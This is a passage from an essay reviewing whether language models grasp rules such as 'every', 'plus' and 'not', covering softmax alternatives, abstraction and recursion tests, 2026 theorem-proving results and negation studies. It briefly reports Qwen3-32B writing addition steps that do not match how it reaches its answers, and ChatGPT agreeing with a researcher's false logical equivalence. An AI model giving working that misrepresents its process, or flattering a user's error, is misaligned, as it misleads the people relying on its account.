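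The researchers blamed softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score. If two items score 10 and 1, the first gets about 8,100 (e⁹) times the weight of the second. They proposed an alternative, scaled signed averaging (SSA), which gives a positive score x a weight proportional to (1 + bx)ⁿ, where the network learns b and n in training. With b = 1 and n = 2, the first item gets about 30 times the weight of the second. Networks with SSA made fewer mistakes on "every" and "some" when tested on sequences of up to 200 numbers, after training on 11 to 40, and on values spread up to 30 times as widely. Results on ordinary language were mixed. In a small language model trained on speech addressed to children, one setting of n raised the score on a grammar test of quantifiers from 71 to 84 per cent, while another lowered it to 65.

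SSA poses a problem for the Kripkean diagnosis. Changing one formula in the network, with the same training examples, was enough for it to generalize the rule further. This suggests that the failure came at least partly from how these networks process numbers, and not from having finitely many examples. Barman and colleagues could call the new formula another built-in bias, but it contains nothing about "every".

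The group also gave the task to Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. With five examples in the prompt, it handled unfamiliar values better than a version with 8 billion parameters, but both failed on longer sequences. The group instructed the model to give only the final list of answers, without explanations or code, so it could not work through the sequence in writing.

### The tests of 2026

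Barman and colleagues tested ten language models for abstraction and recursion. For abstraction, they used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one original problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to turn this into the formula (a − b − c) × d. In the paired problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model has to apply its own formula to these numbers and get $3,485.

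Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, were right 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the time when asked to solve the second problem of each pair directly. When they had to apply their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. This result is useful because the two models would have scored nearly the same on an ordinary benchmark.

With numbers of up to 13 digits, the scores for applying the formula fell to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. But large numbers also made direct solving harder, and Qwen3-32B scored only 36.4 per cent that way. The model had found the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It applied 181 of those formulas correctly to the ordinary numbers and 90 to the largest ones, so most of the decline came from the calculation, after the abstraction had succeeded.

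To test recursion, the researchers gave the models a rule for column addition and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. Qwen3-32B's share of correct sums fell from 90 per cent with 5-digit numbers to 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums, only 24 had correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps lead to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all its tests, it wrote the correct carry about half the time, no better than if it had always written the same digit.

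This shows that a language model's written working may not be how it gets its answer. It is weaker evidence about the meaning of "plus". A pupil who has to use an unfamiliar method may fill in the columns wrongly and get the sum by the old method. We would say that the pupil hadn't followed the instructions, not that they didn't know what addition was.

A geometry test exposed a different weakness. The researchers stated a rule, such as one for checking whether three points lie on a line, and asked for a derivation followed by "yes" or "no". The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 answered 57 per cent of 500 problems correctly, but only 18 per cent of its responses had both a right answer and a sound derivation. The correct answer was "yes" for half the problems, so many of its right answers may have been guesses.

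The researchers also trained several language models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model they trained on numbers of up to 20 digits.

| Help given in training | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra information about the numbers' values and digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
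| Labels marking each digit's position | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The position labels help the network line up the digits but contain no instructions for adding or carrying. Barman and colleagues take the improvement as support for their view, since the help came from outside the examples. The improvement also suggests that the network originally failed partly because it did not line up the digits correctly. Barman and colleagues admit that their tests do not fully separate the ability to represent longer numbers from the ability to add them.

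### From wrong sums to missing meanings

Barman and colleagues expect someone who has the rule to get worse gradually, because of limits on memory or precision, and treat a sudden collapse as the sign of a missing rule. By that test, Qwen3-32B does rather well on the recursive sums. It got 90 per cent of 5-digit sums right, 39 per cent of 35-digit sums and 28 per cent of 50-digit sums. A constant error rate of 2.7 per cent per digit would produce similar scores of 87, 38 and 25 per cent. Llama's fall to zero is steeper than a constant error rate would produce, and the untreated Qwen3-0.6B collapses suddenly from 76 per cent to zero. The evidence for a missing rule is therefore strong for some of these language models and weak for others.

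The test conditions also put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and none of the models had a calculator or could run code. A language model that can run code only has to write an expression such as 68 + 57, and the computer calculates the answer. Barman and colleagues say that tools would fit their argument, because tools add something "beyond finite use". But the language model still has to choose "+" rather than another operation, and the word problems suggest that Qwen3-32B usually chooses correctly. Asher might reply that the computer supplies the meaning of the symbol, much as islander A supplies the meaning of the octopus's messages. But people also use calculators, and we don't conclude from this that they don't know what "plus" means.

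Kripke's argument cannot settle whether language models know a rule, because it applies equally to people. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, and those sums also fit some version of quus. If this shows that language models do not know the rule, it shows that people do not know it either. Only the experiments can reveal a difference between people and language models, and they cover only open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

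### Language models that prove theorems

The strongest systems of 2026 are much more capable. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number grows hardly faster than n, in the sense that for every δ above zero, once n is large enough, every arrangement of n points has fewer than n^(1+δ) such pairs. Refuting this means showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. No finite list of arrangements could show that, but the model found a way to construct infinitely many, using algebraic number theory. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

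In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that only 21 per cent are counterexamples and that most prove or disprove general statements. Of the results, 42 per cent have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One result is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. According to djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November. djbinder recalls that only a few years ago people mocked language models because they could not reliably multiply.

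This record bears on abstraction and recursion. A proof about all numbers often uses abstraction: it begins with "let n be any number" and reasons about n without knowing which number it is. Proof by induction is a form of recursion, because it shows that a statement is true of 0 and that if it is true of one number, it is true of the next. The problems were open, so the systems could not have copied the solutions from their training data. By Asher's standard of correct inference, a system that can solve such problems has a good command of "every". Barman and colleagues conclude that models "have not really mastered these principles", which may be true of the models they tested but is not credible for systems like these.

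They could answer that the proofs recombine familiar methods. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" for the unit-distance problem. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, sorts the advances up to then into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. But applying a known technique correctly to a new case is extending a rule, so they would be conceding the point in dispute.

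A better answer is that published proofs are selected successes. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues, and by 10 October it had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14. The published proofs therefore show what the model can do, but not how often it reasons correctly. Mathematicians also discard and repair proofs, though, and on Kripke's own account such correction is what holds a speaker to a rule.

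Barman and colleagues could also say that their thesis concerns learning from use alone. Developers train reasoning models further by rewarding correct solutions, and the models write long chains of working before they answer. On this view, the theorems of 2026 show what such additions can achieve and do not refute the thesis about pure prediction. This defence is reasonable, but it means the thesis no longer covers the language models most people use.

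## Errors of logic, and when a language model can be trusted

Unlike the thesis about pure prediction, Asher's practical warnings concern systems that people use. In 2023, Asher and colleagues imagined a robot that has to tighten every screw of a door and must never walk on an aeroplane's wing. Tightening most of the screws isn't good enough if lives or a lot of money are at stake. They conclude that language models have no formal guarantees and that we "cannot fully trust them" where reasoning has to be accurate.

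This conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Nobody can guarantee that a language model will always reason correctly.
- Errors will persist however much developers train it.
- A particular system is too unreliable for a particular job.

Language models do lack a guarantee, but so do human mechanics, and the lack of one doesn't show how often errors occur. The prediction that errors will persist rests partly on the theorem about "every", whose assumptions are doubtful, so it needs support from experiments. Whether a system is reliable enough for a job depends on how often it makes errors and how serious its errors are. If a robot misreads one instruction in 10,000 and receives 200 a day, it will misread one about every 50 days, which may be tolerable in a furniture factory but not in an aircraft hangar.

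### Answers that ignore the text

Some of the experimental support comes from the earlier study by Chaturvedi and colleagues. They call a system semantically faithful if its answers depend on what a text means, so that a relevant change in the meaning changes the answer. They trained six language models, small and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, to answer questions about short stories, and then deleted the sentences that contained the answers. In one story, a kitten lives in a barn, and a single sentence mentions that she isn't alone there. XLNet correctly answered "no" when asked whether she lived alone, but it still answered "no" after they deleted that sentence.

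Before the deletions, the six models answered 67 to 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Afterwards they still gave the previously correct answer to 44 to 58 per cent, although the stories no longer supported it. When the researchers added stories with deletions to the training data, with "unknown" as the right answer, the retrained models gave the old answer in only 5 to 6 per cent of cases.

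The success of retraining suggests that the models erred because they had had little opportunity to learn when to answer "unknown". Only 1.3 per cent of the original training questions had no answer. The models answer most questions by copying words from the story, so the researchers put the missing answer back as a loose fragment, as in "Alan works in an office. park." A retrained model could have used this as a clue, learning to answer "unknown" whenever such a fragment appeared. When the researchers used a complete but irrelevant sentence instead, the retrained RoBERTa-large gave the old answer only 6 per cent of the time, but BERT-large gave it 33 per cent of the time.

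Negation was harder to fix. For 275 yes-or-no questions, the researchers rewrote the relevant passage to reverse the right answer. Accuracy fell by about 20 points for all six models, and the retraining made no significant difference. RoBERTa-large, the best of them, fell from 94 to 73 per cent, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a larger model from 2022, fell from 94 to 62.

However, few of these errors concern the word "not". Only about 25 of the 275 changes simply added or removed "no" or "not", and the models generally handled those. Some of the other changes don't strictly reverse the answer. In one story, a kicked-in door became an open one, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". The researchers count "no" as the right answer to whether someone broke into the house, but the new text doesn't settle the question.

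A similar problem affects a test with sentences such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house". When asked whether there was a red car, text-davinci-003 answered "not necessarily" in 14 of 26 cases and "no" in the other 12. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite this as a sign of instability. The answers are inconsistent, but "not necessarily" is the better one by Asher's own standard, because the sentence does not entail that there was no red car.

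### Strong hallucinations

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) offer a more general reason to expect errors of logic. They call an output a strong hallucination if no coherent degree of belief could support it, whatever the facts. An example is the claim that Marseille both is and isn't the capital of France. The claim that Marseille is the capital is false, but a misinformed person could consistently believe it.

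In one example, they told Llama 2, an open language model, to answer "entailment" if the second of two sentences could not be false when the first was true. They gave it "A young girl rides her bike" and "This little girl is riding her bike". Llama 2 wrote that the second sentence could not be false, and then answered "neutral".

Asher and Bhar argue that such errors are unavoidable. A coherent believer's probabilities for a sentence φ and its negation ¬φ add up to 1, but a language model spreads its probability over all the strings it could write. It might give "It is raining" a probability of 0.02 and "It is not raining" 0.01, which leaves 0.97 for everything else. Their first proposition is that a language model must strongly hallucinate if it gives any probability to strings other than φ and ¬φ. A coherent believer also gives every logical truth a probability of 1, but the probabilities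 a language model gives them as strings can't add up to more than 1.

The arithmetic is correct, but this argument, like the one about "every", wrongly equates the probability of a wording with a degree of belief. No speaker could meet this standard, because the probabilities of saying "It is raining" and "It is not raining" would have to add up to 1, and so would those of "It is Tuesday" and "It is not Tuesday", giving an impossible total of 2.

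The probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" when answering a question are again a better measure of its confidence. Asher and Bhar found that large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, after training on questions and answers, handled simple negated sentences perfectly in this format. They suggest the models treated "yes" and "no" as the only two possibilities, which approximates the logical meaning of negation.

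Yes-or-no answers can still be incoherent across questions. Suppose a language model gives a 70 per cent probability that it is raining and, when asked separately, a 60 per cent probability that it isn't. By those probabilities, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and 60 cents is a fair price for one worth €1 if it doesn't. Buying both at those prices would lose 30 cents whether or not it rained.

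Asher and Bhar predict that language models will accept losing bets of this kind, but their example from ChatGPT is unconvincing. They offered it a choice between $10 if "It is not the case that the weather is humid" was true, which had a probability of 0.6, and $20 if it was false. ChatGPT chose the $20 bet, which is the better one because it is worth $8 on average, while the $10 bet is worth $6. Its mistake was to agree when the researchers suggested that the sentence was logically equivalent to "The weather is dry and sunny", since weather can be dry and cloudy.

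Their second proposition is that a language model will eventually go wrong if its chain of reasoning is long enough. Each step has a probability below 1, so the probability of the whole chain shrinks until, they argue, some irrelevant continuation becomes more likely than the valid next step. This doesn't follow, because the next step depends on its probability given the steps so far, which need not fall as the chain grows. A simpler reason to worry about long chains is that a reasoner that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps will get through 700 steps without a mistake only about half the time. But that is also true of people, who deal with it by checking their work.

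*Language Without Propositions* (2026) offers a related diagnosis that avoids the confusion about wordings. It argues that language models hallucinate because they do not internally represent propositions, the things that are true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they write. This claim concerns what happens inside the network, and the probabilities of strings cannot settle it.

### Turning p into 1 − p

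The remedy that Asher and Bhar propose is useful even if their proof fails. A language model normally processes "not" as one more word in the input. Asher and Bhar instead treat it as an operation that turns the probability p of a statement into 1 − p. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris at 0.8, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. For "The capital of France is not", the operation gives 0.2, 0.85 and 0.95. These numbers add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities that each word comes next. Asher and Bhar reinterpret them as how assertible each statement is. This relies on the distinction between wordings and statements that their proof overlooks.

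In one experiment, they applied the operation to sentences with a missing word. Without it, RoBERTa-large filled the gap with the same word in a sentence and its negation in 1,038 of 2,926 cases. With the operation it never did so, but the method guarantees this result because it reverses the order of the model's five top-ranked words.

The entailment tests are more informative. In them, Llama 2 had to judge how two sentences were related when one or both contained a negation.

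| Test | Llama 2 alone | With the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed or not entailed | 71% | 80% |
| Entailed, contradicted or neither | 43% | 72% |
| Same three answers, after training on pairs without negation | 46% | 73% |

These are large gains, and the method needed no training examples with negation. But someone had to identify which part of each sentence the "not" applies to. "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" denies that the man was asleep but not that he had blue shoes. The researchers divided up the sentences themselves, so they supplied part of what a speaker has to know to understand "not". Most of the remaining errors came from Llama 2's judgements about simpler sentences without negation. When the researchers supplied the correct judgements, the method reached 94 to 96 per cent.

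### Negation in 2025 and 2026

Small language models still handled negation badly in 2025. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) asked four of them to detect hallucinations before and after adding a "not" that reversed the correct verdict. On one set of questions, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 77 to 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Elkins and Chun found that open models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation.

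Newer and larger systems also make mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. People rarely ask such questions, so a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a slip, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures.

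The models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If they turned the answer's probability p into 1 − p, a model that was more confident that Madrid is the capital would be less likely to name Madrid as a city that isn't the capital. Inside four open models, Yoon and colleagues found components that suppress the original answer and others that promote an alternative the model tends to give, such as Paris. The suppression can be too weak when the original answer has strong support.

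Yoon and colleagues then trained models to move further away from the answers they were more confident in, which reduced the failures. This supports Asher and Bhar's idea of what "not" should do to a model's preferences. It also suggests that ordinary training can bring a network closer to doing this without a separate logical operation.

The best language models can reason very well with "not" when the rules are explicit. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules such as "b is true if c is not true", many of which formed loops, and told the models how to interpret "not". Under one interpretation, "not c" holds if every attempt to prove c fails, much as a court presumes innocence until someone proves guilt. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 questions correctly across four interpretations. Three open models scored between 31 and 74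 per cent, depending on the interpretation.

Claude Sonnet 5 had a perfect score on puzzles that most people would fail to solve, but it gave the same answer to 40 per cent of much simpler questions after they were negated. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a speaker either grasps "not" or doesn't. It also means that success on one kind of task is weak evidence of reliability on another, even if both depend on the same word.

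### Building in structure

Asher recommends building linguistic structure into language models instead of only making them larger. He and his colleagues want to give the models knowledge about language that narrows the hypotheses the models consider. The perfect scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that further training can achieve at least part of what Asher wants this structure to do.

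Asher also signed a 2023 position paper from ANITI, which describes generative AI systems as far too fragile for essential tasks and currently incapable of reasoning. It recommends hybrid learning, which combines such systems with explicit knowledge and other kinds of AI. The paper is a collective statement, so it may not reflect Asher's views in every detail. Its judgement about reasoning is out of date now that language models prove open conjectures.

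Better logic would prevent only some hallucinations. In *Une revue sur les hallucinations des LLM*, Metheniti, Bhar and Asher (2025) distinguish outputs that depart from the user's request or the context, those that get facts wrong, and those that invent facts. They place strong hallucinations among the logical inconsistencies in the first group. Many of the causes they list, such as outdated training data and human raters who prefer flattering answers, have nothing to do with logical words. For example, a language model trained on old data can name the wrong French prime minister without making a logical error.

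### Checking from outside

People can also trust a result without trusting the system that produced it. If Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the language model that wrote it understands "every". Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Metheniti and colleagues describe a similar method for ordinary reasoning, in which a system translates a problem into symbols and then verifies both the translation and the reasoning. They are more sceptical about using language models to judge their own or each other's output, because the models make mistakes in judging too.

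Translation is the weak point of this approach. When Bao and colleagues had language models translate the rules for a program that applies them exactly, the models' results improved, but only part of the gap closed. Asher and Bhar object that a language model used only as a translator can't contribute its deep knowledge of what words mean. But it could write down some of that knowledge as extra premises, such as "all men are mortal", which people could inspect.

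Where there is no formal checker, tests can still establish an error rate. If a robot completes 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. This holds whether or not the robot understands its instructions, but only if the trials resemble its real work. A test using only ordinary stories would have given RoBERTa-large a score of 94 per cent and would not have shown how badly it did on the rewritten ones.

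Some checks on the aircraft robot are simple. A sensor can measure how tight each screw is, and a program can compare the measurements with a list of all the screws in the door. A separate controller can block any route across the wing. Neither check involves interpreting English, because an engineer has already worked out what "every screw" and "never" require. But if the robot has to follow instructions that no engineer has seen, the language model must work out what they require. If it misreads them, a check based on that misreading would approve the wrong action.
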